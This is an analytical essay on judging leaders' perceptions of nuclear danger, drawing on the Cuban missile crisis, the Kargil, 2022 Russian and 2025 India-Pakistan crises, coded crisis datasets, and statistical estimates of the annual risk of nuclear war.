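By October 1962 the Soviets had more than five times as many missiles as Kaysen remembered. Green and Long acknowledge that his assessment might have been out of date, but cite others who still thought the Soviet force vulnerable. They also note that Soviet submarines had to come within a few hundred miles of the American coast to fire, and that the US Navy detected several during the crisis. According to a later official history, there was a "distinct, if small, probability" that an American attack could have prevented any significant retaliation. This estimate supports Green and Long's view that the Soviet position was desperate, but it also means significant retaliation was still likely.

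Bell and Macdonald reply that Kaysen's sketch may have had little influence on war planning, and historians who have looked into it share their doubts. The objection matters because a staff paper on what an attack might have achieved does not necessarily show what the president expected from one.

In 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Kennedy on the American plan for nuclear war. He warned that some Soviet long-range weapons would hit the United States even if it attacked first. Bell and Macdonald take this as evidence that Kennedy knew a first strike could not protect the country. Green and Long think this reading makes sense only if a first strike has to disarm the enemy completely to count as an advantage. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who stressed how lopsided the result would have been. The United States would have suffered unspecified damage, while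 the Soviet Union would have faced massive destruction whichever side struck first.

Green and Long also cite a memorandum to McNamara from November 1962, shortly after the peak of the crisis, in which the Joint Chiefs called a first-strike capability "feasible and desirable". Bell and Macdonald point out that the Joint Chiefs conceded in the same memorandum that the United States could not eliminate the Soviet strategic forces, and that the memorandum was about planning for later years.

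Kennedy's statements about how much military advantage mattered were inconsistent. In June 1961 he told French president Charles de Gaulle that the advantage of striking first was so great that the United States could not risk waiting if Soviet forces attacked, even with conventional weapons. Two weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, he suggested that a confrontation over Berlin might be better now than later, while the military balance was still favourable. During the crisis he was more dismissive, remarking that the Soviets already had enough weapons to blow up the United States.

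Bell and Macdonald give more weight to what he said during the crisis, because the nuclear balance had been shifting quickly and the stakes were highest then. This argument answers the remark to de Gaulle well, but it answers the remark about Berlin less well, since the balance cannot have changed much in two weeks. Still, a president can believe his position is getting worse without believing a first strike would be bearable.

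Two of the other statements that Green and Long cite are weaker evidence than they appear. One is an official's note from December 1962 recording what McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, implied about Kennedy's feelings on striking first. The other is Kennedy's remark on 29 October that everybody would use nuclear weapons "in extremis". In his next sentence, which Bell and Macdonald provide, he warned that using even a tactical weapon risked things getting out of control very quickly.

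Later testimony can be biased. Two decades after the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara, Bundy and four other former officials declared that American nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor. Green and Long discount this because the men were involved in fierce public debates about nuclear policy, and because some of them had spoken more favourably of superiority during the crisis. Bell and Macdonald accept that the testimony is biased but think it still has some value as evidence. Kaysen's reference to a "highly confident first strike" calls for the same caution because it comes from a 1988 interview, although his written analysis from 1961 supports it.

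The earlier calculation about first strikes helps reconcile Kennedy's statements. In that example, striking first reduced the loss only from 1,000 to 800, so a leader had to be more than 80 percent sure of an enemy attack to justify it. If striking first reduced the loss to 300, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. Kennedy could therefore have believed that the United States would do much better by striking first and still have seen no reason to do so in October 1962, as long as he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was unlikely. With de Gaulle he was discussing a war that the Soviets had already begun, when a nuclear attack would have been much more likely.

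This calculation has no fixed point at which a reduction in damage becomes a "meaningful" advantage. Bell and Macdonald accuse Green and Long of treating any reduction as meaningful, even if several American cities would still have been destroyed. Their own threshold is higher but short of a perfect disarming strike, and they don't say exactly where it lies. They reject a low threshold partly because it would put the Cuban missile crisis in the same category as a crisis with North Korea today, although American incentives in the two cases are very different. They add that the threshold probably falls as the stakes rise.

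Those are fair reasons for designing a classification that way, but they are not evidence of what Kennedy perceived. A threshold that changes with the stakes also gives researchers more freedom to make a case fit. Green and Long warn that scholars tend to resolve ambiguities in favour of the theories they already hold, and Bell and Macdonald agree that nuclear crises are inherently hard to interpret.

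Green and Long's alternative has a similar weakness. They separate military reasons for a first strike from political reasons to use a few weapons as a bargaining move, and say the political reasons are always present. Bell and Macdonald object that this rules out crises without political reasons by definition, instead of checking whether any have occurred.

Green and Long have the stronger case about what American forces could do. But the evidence from the crisis itself favours Bell and Macdonald on what Kennedy thought he could gain, and under their rule the classification depends on that belief.

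### The odds Kennedy gave and the dangers he did not know about

The best-known estimate of the danger in 1962, Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even, is also a recollection. It comes from a biography by his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, published in 1965, after Kennedy's death. Sorensen reported what Kennedy said after the crisis about what he had thought during it. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians judging in hindsight, which makes Kennedy's recollection look like a scholarly finding.

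Taken literally, Kennedy's odds are hard to reconcile with a simple calculation, because a one-in-three risk of war is worth taking only if the benefit of success is at least half as great as the harm of war. It is hard to believe that he valued the removal of the missiles so highly, since he agreed with McNamara that they did not change the military balance. He may have meant a war that stopped short of a full nuclear exchange. He may also have thought that giving way would lead to war over Berlin, so that backing down was dangerous too. Or he may have been expressing how frightening the crisis felt afterwards.

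Whatever Kennedy meant by his estimate, it could not have included several dangers. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) recounts how McNamara learned of them at a conference in Havana in 1992. There had been about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the 10,000 that American planners had assumed, and the local commander had controlled Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons for several days at the height of the crisis. McNamara had to grab the table to steady himself, and then said that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war with a probability of 99 percent.

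McNamara's figure is conditional on a US invasion. If the chance of an invasion was one in ten, the figure implies a risk of about 10 percent by that route. As Katzenstein notes, it is also falsely precise. It is better evidence of how shocked McNamara was in 1992 than of the probability in 1962.

American commanders also did not know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October US forces were hunting one of these submarines. In Bell and Macdonald's account, its commander took American depth charges for an attack and ordered his officers to ready the nuclear torpedoes. In Katzenstein's account, the submarine had already surfaced for lack of air and battery power when American planes dropped flares and fired tracer bullets, and a commander ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer, stayed on the bridge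 long enough to read an apologetic signal from an American ship. Both accounts describe a serious danger that Washington did not perceive, but they differ on what provoked the order, so it is hard to say how close the submarine came to firing or what would have prevented the incident.

These discoveries show that the actual danger depended partly on facts that Kennedy and his advisers could not have worked out, however carefully they reasoned. They do not prove that the odds Kennedy gave were too low. A cautious leader might have allowed for surprises without knowing what they would be, and Kennedy might have overestimated other dangers, such as Khrushchev's willingness to fight.

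Hindsight distorts memories of fear as well as estimates of danger. Katzenstein draws on the psychologist James Blight, who compared interviews with the secret recordings of Kennedy's meetings. Blight argues that once people know a crisis ended peacefully, they turn it into a coherent story and forget the dread of not knowing how it would end. On this view, McNamara, who called the situation "damned dangerous" in October 1962, could no longer recover in 1992 the fear he had felt.

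Recordings made at the time are better evidence of such feelings, but they are incomplete. Kennedy also acted without his advisers' knowledge, so an adviser could describe the meetings honestly and still misunderstand his decision. Some participants had reasons to mislead. In December 1962 two journalists close to Kennedy published an inside account that praised his nerve and depicted Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) reports that the account quoted an official as saying Stevenson "wanted a Munich". Kennedy had by then privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A scholar who relied on the inside account would overestimate American resolve and underestimate how much Kennedy conceded to avoid war.

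Morgan (2023) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that such accounts, including Sorensen's biography, dominated early writing about the crisis. Later researchers have described the crisis as a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and luck.

The strongest evidence that perceptions mattered in 1962 is that people with much the same information, considering the same American stakes and forces, reached different conclusions. Sorensen told the Harvard Gazette that most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. He had an interest in making Kennedy look wiser than his advisers, but Katzenstein also reports that hawks and doves still disagreed after ten days of meetings. Outside the government, Schelling was exhilarated by the prospect of Khrushchev's humiliation and could not understand why the president's circle was so anxious.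 A president who shared the hawks' view of the danger might well have invaded, and American troops would then have met the Soviet battlefield weapons.

### Kargil and the cost of restraint

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied heights near Kargil overlooking the road from Srinagar to Ladakh. India counterattacked uphill and in late May sent in aircraft, but ordered the pilots to stay on its side of the line so that Pakistan would not see the attacks as escalation. By 28 May India had lost a helicopter and two aircraft, Sood (2026) notes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, but it kept the order in place. Because Indian troops could not attack Pakistani supply lines across the border or open a second front to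 spread out the defenders, they suffered heavier casualties.

Restraint that leads to extra casualties is better evidence of a belief than a memoir is, because a government has little reason to accept those casualties to support a story it does not believe. But it does not show which belief led to the restraint. Indian leaders may have feared nuclear war, a larger conventional war or the loss of international sympathy. When the army chief told Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee that a second front might become necessary, Vajpayee reportedly replied in alarm that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. India had been willing to invade Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, before Pakistan had nuclear weapons. But Sood says that restraint also helped India politically. Foreign governments urged Pakistan to respect the Line of Control, and President Bill Clinton told its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw.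 The threat of nuclear war probably influenced India's decision, but India had other good reasons to stay on its own side of the line.

Whether Pakistan prepared nuclear weapons is less clear. Bruce Riedel, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, wrote that American intelligence had picked up signs of such preparations. Pervez Musharraf, the Pakistani army chief, denied having moved any nuclear assets. Sood notes that if Pakistan meant the alleged preparations as a message to India, they had no effect. But some Indian generals later said that the Pakistani threat was real and that India made preparations in response. In the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?*, Pakistani analysts say that Pakistan knew the Indian air force would not cross the line, and so had no reason to make even an implicit nuclear threat. These accounts cannot all be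 right, and most come from people with reasons to exaggerate or deny the danger.

Bell and Macdonald classify Kargil as a staircase crisis. Pakistan had a reason to use nuclear weapons first if India's stronger army broke through, but they think leaders on both sides could control how far the conflict went, partly because Pakistan's red lines were fairly clear. They cite a list of conditions for nuclear use by Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, which included the loss of much of the country's territory or armed forces. But Kidwai first spelled out those conditions in January 2002, more than two years after the crisis, according to Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. His list therefore cannot show that India knew the red lines in 1999, though it may have guessed them correctly.

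The evidence that Pakistan's leaders were in control is also mixed. Sood writes that the generals had not fully briefed the civilian government before the incursion. The generals may have controlled their forces well even if Sharif did not, so the classification depends partly on who counts as Pakistan's leader.

### Russia in the autumn of 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces were routing the Russian army in parts of Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use every available weapon to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. American intelligence agencies then secretly told President Joe Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that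 the agencies based this estimate partly on intercepted Russian military communications.

The estimate is much less ambiguous than Kennedy's odds, because analysts wrote it down at the time and stated its conditions. Quoting the 50 percent without those conditions overstates the risk. If the chance of such a collapse was one in five, the combined risk of a collapse followed by nuclear use was at most 10 percent. Russia kept control of Crimea, so the absence of nuclear use is little evidence of whether the analysts were right.

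Perkovich considers this the only serious Russian nuclear threat between February 2022 and the end of 2024. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 threats in the same period, mostly because it used a different definition. Perkovich separates allusions, which remind an audience that a state has nuclear weapons, from threats that combine a clear demand with physical preparations for use. He adds that some preparations are only gestures meant for the other side to notice, while others protect weapons from attack.

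His judgment about autumn 2022 relies on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. There are no public details of what Russian forces did, and he has heard only vague hints that they may have been preparing short-range nuclear weapons. His chart of the case shows what the assessment would be if they were. There is therefore good evidence of what Washington feared but only weak evidence of what Putin intended. In late October Putin said that Russia had only hinted at nuclear weapons in response to Western statements, but he could have said this whether or not he had seriously considered using them.

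### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked what it said were nine terrorist sites there. Over the next three days the two countries fought with drones, missiles and artillery, and on 10 May India struck Pakistani military airfields. A ceasefire began that afternoon. President Donald Trump said his government had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war".

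Analysts from both countries give a different account. Sood, a former Indian ambassador, writes that neither side made nuclear threats or gestures, and Yusuf and Zeb find "no nuclear signalling of note". Moeed Yusuf is a former Pakistani national security adviser, so he and Sood both have reasons to portray their own governments as responsible. Sood's account is more persuasive because he also clears Pakistan, which Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was accusing of nuclear blackmail.

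The main complication is a reported plan for a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority, which makes the country's nuclear decisions. The reports helped to alarm American officials. Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place, which is consistent with Yusuf and Zeb's account that the prime minister called one and then cancelled it. During a clash in 2019, Pakistan's military spokesman had publicly drawn attention to a meeting of the same body. Merely calling a meeting could therefore serve as a warning, so whether the 2025 conflict was free of nuclear signals depends partly on whether calling this one counts as a signal.

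The 2019 clash between India and Pakistan is also a reason for caution about American claims. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, said that each side had believed the other was preparing for nuclear war and that American officials had spent a few hours convincing them otherwise. According to the BBC, Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner to Pakistan, wrote in his memoir that Pompeo exaggerated both the danger and the American role. Yusuf and Zeb say that Pakistani leaders saw no real sign that India would put nuclear warheads on its missiles. Pompeo had an interest in claiming credit, while Indian officials prefer to say that India settles its disputes with Pakistan without outside help.

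If neither side perceived a nuclear threat in 2025, Trump was wrong about their intentions, but the actual risk may still have been considerable. India claimed that some of the air bases it struck host nuclear assets, although Pakistani sources and American observers dispute this. If the claim was true, Pakistani commanders might have mistaken a conventional attack for an attempt to disarm them. Bell and Macdonald's controllability indicators include this kind of contact between conventional and nuclear forces because it can be dangerous even when no leader intends a threat.

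The American fear of nuclear war also affected events, whether or not it was justified. India and Pakistan had both learned from earlier crises that Washington would press for restraint if it became worried enough. On 8 May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the fighting "none of our business". By the evening of 9 May he had phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. American interests in South Asia had hardly changed in a day, so a new belief about the danger seems to have changed the American government's choice. But the fighting had also intensified, so American officials may have been right that the conflict had become more dangerous even if they were wrong that nuclear war was close. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls those days a "near-war" and judges that the United States was the most effective outside power in the diplomacy that ended it.

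## Measuring perceptions with coded documents and crisis datasets

Historians who disagree about what Kennedy believed can usually find another remark to support their view. In the early 1960s, a group of political scientists at Stanford University tried to measure leaders' perceptions by scoring their statements. They used surviving statements by leaders of five powers from the summer of 1914, when the murder of an Austrian archduke led within weeks to the First World War. Later researchers have coded hundreds of crises since 1918 in less detail. Coding lets scholars compare many cases and check one another's readings, but the results depend heavily on which cases and statements they include.

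### Scoring the documents of July 1914

*Violencia y hostilidad* (Holsti, Brody and North, 2021), the Spanish version of a 1964 paper, describes the method. The Stanford group collected documents signed between 27 June and 4 August 1914 by the people who could commit British, French, Russian, German or Austro-Hungarian resources to foreign policy. For Germany these were the Kaiser, the chancellor, the foreign minister and his deputy. The researchers broke the documents into more than 5,000 "perceptions". For each one, they recorded who was perceiving, whom they perceived, what act or attitude they saw, and its target. Of these perceptions, 986 concerned hostility between the Dual Alliance (Germany and Austria-Hungary) and the Triple Entente (Britain, France and Russia).

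Judges then sorted the statements on a scale from 1 to 9 by how much hostility they expressed. In the same way, they sorted 354 military events, which the researchers had found in newspapers and military histories, by how violent they were. For each coalition, the researchers could compare what the other side did, how hostile the coalition's leaders thought the other side was, how hostile they said they were themselves, and what they did next. Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July shows why the researchers measured perceived and stated hostility as well as actions. Russia meant only to deter Austria-Hungary, but German leaders saw a serious threat and within hours were threatening to mobilise too.

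In the group's first study, in 1961, Zinnes, North and Koch tested the idea that a state will not go to war if it believes it is much weaker than its enemy. They proposed an exception: when leaders feel sufficiently threatened or injured, their own weakness matters much less. The 1914 documents seemed to fit the exception. As leaders mentioned threats more often, they mentioned capability less often. German leaders knew they could not win a war on two fronts that year, but Germany went to war anyway. When the group rescored the documents by intensity, they found that leaders in each country felt injured just as they were making their most important decisions.

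Perceived hostility was also correlated with violence. Holsti and colleagues divided the documents into twelve periods of equal volume and found a correlation of 0.64 between a coalition's hostility score and the violence of its actions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation hardly changed when they controlled for friendship, frustration, satisfaction and the wish to change the status quo. None of those four was clearly related to violence once the other variables were held constant.

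The counts do not establish that hostility *outweighed* known weakness. Leaders may stop writing about a weakness because they have already accepted it, and a state may have good reason to fight at poor odds, as Japan did in 1904. The counts show that knowing about its weakness did not stop Germany, but not whether fear made German leaders disregard their calculations or changed what they thought they would lose by holding back.

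### Did leaders in 1914 exaggerate the threat?

Holsti and colleagues concluded that the Dual Alliance overestimated the Entente's hostility, while the Entente underestimated the Dual Alliance's. In ten of the twelve periods, the Dual Alliance's score for perceived hostility was higher than the score for the violence of the Entente's preceding actions. The gap averaged about 0.7 points over all twelve periods.

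The judges ranked statements against other statements and military acts against other military acts, so a 6 for hostility is not equivalent to a 6 for violence. This comparison treats them as equivalent, so the gap could reflect how the judges used the scales.

The finding about the Entente has a worse problem. Its score for perceived hostility is zero in five of the twelve periods, on a scale that starts at 1, presumably because the judges had no statements of perceived hostility to score. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the Entente's leaders saw intense hostility on 26 July, none on 27 July or on 28 July, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and intense hostility again on 29 July. The apparent underestimate disappears if the empty periods are left out, since the Entente's perceptions exceeded the violence of its opponents in four of the remaining seven, and by about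 0.2 points on average.

Twelve periods are also too few for finer comparisons. The Entente's actions followed its opponents' actions more closely (a correlation of 0.68) than the Dual Alliance's did (0.46), but if the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. Holsti and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dual Alliance's deeper involvement in the crisis. All the scores also tended to rise as war approached, and two rising series will correlate even if neither affects the other.

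Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, objected that the Stanford scores did not measure perceptions accurately and made it impossible to gather useful evidence on misperception. He had already devoted an article, *The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics* (1967), to these studies. He also argued more generally that evidence about a rival's intentions nearly always allows several readings, so a leader who turns out to be wrong may not have distorted anything. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but both fitted each ambiguous Nazi move into what they already believed.

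One of the Stanford group's own results supports Jervis's doubts. In 1963 Zinnes found that states expressed hostility when they felt they were its targets, and aimed it at the state they held responsible. But the hostility one state expressed towards another correlated negatively with the hostility the second perceived, perhaps because of the research design. Either leaders in 1914 were badly out of touch with what their rivals were saying, or the scores are a poor tool for finding out whether they were. McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, later tried to model the link directly, assuming that how hostile a rival seems depends only on how hostile it seemed just before and on the hostile messages that have just arrived.

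A later study, *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003), examined how British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 reported or paraphrased statements from each side. Reports of the other side's statements accentuated the language of power, while reports of their own side's statements toned it down. This comes closer to measuring misperception, because researchers can check a paraphrase against the original statement. Winter contrasts 1914 with American and Soviet newspaper coverage of the Cuban missile crisis. But the two crises differ in too many ways to show that distorted reporting helped cause war in 1914 or that its absence helped prevent war in 1962.

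### Five hundred crises since 1918

Holsti and colleagues accepted that they could learn little from 1914 about when an exchange of threats dies down. To learn that, researchers need to study crises that ended peacefully as well as those that ended in war. Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project in 1975 to collect both. At the time, according to the ICB's *Project Info*, scholars had little systematic knowledge of crises outside Europe or among weak states. The current ICB dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors (states that experienced a crisis) between 1918 and 2021.

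The project defines crises at two levels. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a state is in a *foreign policy crisis* when its top decision-makers perceive a threat, a time limit and likely fighting. The time limit does not have to be short. An *international crisis* requires hostile interactions between states to intensify, with a high probability of fighting, and to challenge the structure of a global or regional system. During a war, an adverse change in the military balance can take the place of the first condition. The Cuban missile crisis is thus one international crisis made up of three foreign policy crises, those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba.

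Scholars and their research assistants use news archives, academic studies and advice from regional experts to find and code the cases, and they write a narrative summary of each crisis. They therefore usually rely on other people's accounts to infer what leaders perceived. Experts still dispute how to code the nuclear balance of 1962, even though they have secret recordings to help them. Coders have much less evidence for a border clash between two closed governments.

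The definition also makes it hard to study the effects of perception. Every crisis actor is in the dataset because its leaders saw a danger of fighting. Researchers would need to compare those leaders with others who faced the same danger and failed to see it, but the dataset mostly leaves out the latter.

Suppose leaders recognised the danger in 600 of 1,000 otherwise identical confrontations and missed it in 400, and that fighting broke out in 120 of the first group and 40 of the second. All 600 would enter the data. The 40 probably would too, because an attack makes the danger obvious. Truman's misjudgment about China in October 1950, for example, is famous because China attacked. The 360 missed dangers that ended without fighting would not be recorded. A researcher would then find that every missed danger ended in fighting, when only 10 percent did, half the rate for recognised dangers.

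Studies of deterrence face a related problem, which *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) illustrates with nuclear weapons. If 100 governments consider challenging a nuclear-armed state and fear of its weapons stops 90 of them, the ten that go ahead will be the least afraid. If researchers study only those ten crises, nuclear weapons will seem to do little to restrain governments, although they prevented 90 crises. This is called a selection effect, because the process that decides which cases enter the data also changes the relationship that researchers want to measure.

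### Dangers that only one side saw

Some cases in the ICB data do include a government that saw no crisis. In a *one-sided crisis*, one state perceives a crisis because of something its adversary said or did, but the adversary does not think it is in one. *One-Sided Crises in the International System* (Hewitt and Wilkenfeld, 1999) identified 109 such cases between 1918 and 1994 and compared them with ordinary crises. One-sided crises were less likely to turn violent, even after controlling for other known predictors of violence.

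This is some evidence that shared fear is dangerous, since a side that doesn't expect a fight has no reason to strike first. But the real situation could also explain both a government's calm and the peaceful outcome. A government that doesn't intend to fight, and knows that its opponent is too weak to attack, will correctly conclude that it is not in a crisis.

A crisis can be one-sided without either government making a mistake. In August 1950 Bulgaria gave its Turkish inhabitants three months to leave. Iakhnis and James code Turkey as facing a threat and a deadline because it expected a wave of refugees. They code Bulgaria as facing neither because it had acted to antagonise Turkey and to profit from the deportations. Both governments may have understood the situation well. To distinguish cases like this from those in which one government failed to see the other's fears, researchers would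 need to know what the government coded as unthreatened believed about its opponent's fears, and the coding of a crisis as one-sided does not include that.

### Near crises

The dispute over the deportations is one of 86 *near crises* between 1918 and 2015 that Iakhnis and James identified. In a near crisis, leaders perceive a threat and a finite time to respond, but not a heightened probability of military hostilities. Their dataset includes only near crises that never grew into full ones.

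Two researchers independently searched each month's news for candidates, and a candidate went forward if at least a third of the team supported it. The team then checked it against academic sources and consulted a regional expert if members still disagreed. They rejected about half the candidates at the first stage, and only about a quarter of those that reached the second went straight into the dataset. Iakhnis and James think they have probably missed some cases, especially in Africa and in the early decades, because disputes that don't escalate get little press coverage.

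They compared the near crises with 470 full crises from the ICB data.

| Characteristic | Near crises | Full crises |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a violent act | 22% | 47% |
| Involved only one or two states | 64% | 20% |
| Arose outside a long-running conflict | 66% | 42% |
| Involved states that share a border | 38% | 68% |
| Took place in the Middle East | 17% | 15% |

The figures for shared borders are based on the counts in the article. Its text swaps two of the percentages and therefore describes the result as surprising. The counts actually agree with earlier research, which found that neighbours are more prone to conflict.

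Of the 470 crises, 98 became wars, and Iakhnis and James also estimated which factors made war more likely. A violent start raised the probability of war by 5.5 percentage points with other factors held at typical values. Going from one or two states to more than six raised it from 2.6 to 17.5 percent, though states may also join a crisis because it is getting worse. Location in the Middle East raised it from 3.9 to 8.1 percent, even though the region accounted for about the same share of near crises as of full crises. The factors that make a dispute frightening are therefore not always the ones that turn it into a war, and a study that starts with full crises can find only the factors that turn crises into wars.

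The near crises are less useful for isolating the effect of perception. They began violently less than half as often as full crises, and they more often involved distant states with no long-running conflict between them. Their leaders probably saw little danger of fighting because the actual danger was low. A fairer test would compare near crises and full crises that began in the same way between similar states, but only 19 of the near crises began with a violent act, which leaves few cases for matching.

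Even careful coding can depend on whose perceptions count. The list includes the Black Brant scare of January 1995, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a missile. Under the project's definitions, the scare should be a full crisis if Russia's top leaders thought, even briefly, that fighting had become more likely. Coding it as a near crisis implies that the leaders never thought so, even if the radar operators did.

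### Opening moves and later violence

Researchers can also use the ICB data to study what leaders do once they perceive a crisis. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) followed the first three moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. A challenger triggers a crisis for a defender, the defender responds, and the challenger responds in turn. The researchers coded each move as violent or non-violent, then modeled the second and third moves together to account for unobserved factors that might affect both.

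Beardsley and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses about when one side's restraint, or its violence, would lead the other to hold back, and the data supported five. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent trigger without violence if the challenger had high military spending or many allies. The researchers' explanation is that restraint by a strong state does not look like weakness. For example, when an American delegation accused North Korea in October 2002 of acquiring nuclear weapons technology, North Korea admitted it the next day. One exception came in November 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly entered its airspace.

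The other three supported hypotheses concern pressure from a state's own public and allies. Challengers with good human rights records were more likely to return restraint. Challengers and defenders were also more likely to do so if they had an ally with many other alliances, perhaps because such an ally does not want a reckless partner to drag it into a war.

Incentives could explain all of these results at least as well as perceptions could. Spending and alliances measure a state's strength, not how the other side perceived it, and a defender facing a strong challenger has more to lose by shooting first. The only explanatory variable based on leaders' perceptions, how grave a threat they felt, had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected. They had predicted that restraint by a state facing a grave threat would be met with restraint, but it was met with violence more often.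 Violence was more likely to provoke violence when the stakes were low. In 36 of the crises, the actors perceived only a low threat but all three moves were violent, as in the 2014 border fighting between India and Pakistan.

Beardsley and colleagues suggest that leaders retaliate more freely when they think the fighting cannot spread far. If so, fear of a larger war restrains them, which is consistent with the idea of brinkmanship. But they call this explanation speculative because they came up with it after seeing the result.

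Selection may explain why defenders responded to the challenger's military spending and alliances, but challengers did not respond to the defender's. A challenger usually knows how strong its opponent is before it starts a crisis, and those that fear its strength do not start one. The defender does not choose the crisis, so its fear of a strong opponent can still show up in the data.

### Coding what leaders thought, sentence by sentence

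Coding a crisis as "violent" or "non-violent" leaves out most of what happened, including what leaders learned and when. A newer dataset, ICBe, breaks the project's narrative summaries into separate events. Coders read 471 summaries covering 1918 to 2017 and recorded up to three events per sentence, classifying each as a thought, a speech or an action. They could also nest one event inside another, for example to record that one government learned of another's threat to attack. The dataset contains 18,783 events.

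ICBe is useful for studying perception because it records the order of events. Researchers can check, across hundreds of crises, whether a government raised its alert level before or after it discovered a rival's deployment, and can rule out the discovery as the cause if the alert came first.

The coding of thoughts is still limited and uncertain. Only 12 of the 119 types of behaviour in ICBe are thoughts, compared with 94 types of action. Two experts and two novices usually coded each crisis. The other coders agreed with an expert's label for a sentence 65 percent of the time and with a novice's label 31 percent of the time. Removing labels with too little support raised agreement to 73 percent. Coders reported low confidence in about a fifth of the sentences, often because the text did not fit the categories or gave too little information.

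The summaries also leave things out. A check made for ICBe compared the summary of the Cuban missile crisis with 2,020 documents about it. The summary contained 17 of 51 listed details, each of which appeared in at least five documents. For the 2014 crisis over Crimea and the Donbas, the summary contained 23 of 30. Some of the missing Cuban details were background, such as the nationalisation of businesses, but a researcher who wants to know what Kennedy had heard by a given day would still need the archives. Because ICBe uses the ICB project's list of cases, it adds nothing about dangerous confrontations that no government recognised as a crisis.

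## How the actual probability of catastrophe is estimated

To show that a leader misjudged a danger, a researcher needs a separate estimate of how great the danger was. Nobody can estimate the probability of nuclear war by counting past cases, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence of the probability and that expert judgment is often all analysts have. Analysts can still learn a little from the years without nuclear war, and they can break the path to war into steps that are easier to judge.

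### What 77 years without nuclear war imply

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 2026 the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear powers and no nuclear war. If every year carried the same risk, p, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be (1 − p)^77. That is 46 percent if p is 1 percent and 5 percent if p is about 3.8 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with any constant annual risk from zero to about 3.8 percent. At the top of that range, the chance of a nuclear war within 18 years would be about even.

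Laplace's rule of succession can be applied to the same record. After S events in T trials, it estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), which here is 1/79, or about 1.3 percent a year. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every level of risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. That implies a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the first year and only a 1 in 78 chance of going as long as we actually have without one.

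*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the result also depends on how the analyst divides up time. If each year is a trial, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years. If the whole 77 years is one trial, it gives 33 percent. The paper proposes a version without this flaw, in which the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). This puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1.3 percent for the next year and 50 percent for the next 77. But the paper warns that the estimate will be too high if there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

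*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests adding a number M to the denominator to reflect how likely war seemed before the record began. Because the record of peace is short, the estimate still depends heavily on this starting assumption. If the assumed risk in the first year was about 1 in 50, the estimate for next year falls to 1/129, or 0.8 percent. If it was about 1 in 500, the estimate falls to 0.17 percent.

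### What the constant-risk assumption hides

An analyst who projects a fixed annual risk into the future also assumes that nothing will change the estimate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two models that both start at 5 percent a year. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6 percent if the risk stays fixed and 17 percent if the estimate falls with each peaceful year. The same correction applies to Laplace's figure of 1.3 percent a year. Held fixed, it implies a 72 percent chance of war within a century, but reapplying the rule after each peaceful year gives 56 percent.

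An annual average is also a poor estimate of the risk in a crisis year. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and 0.2 percent in each of the other 76 years. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 77 years would be 57 percent, the same as with a constant annual risk of 0.7 percent. But 0.7 percent is more than three times the risk in a quiet year and far below the risk in 1962. The 3.8 percent limit does not apply to single years either, because one very dangerous year is compatible with the absence of nuclear war.

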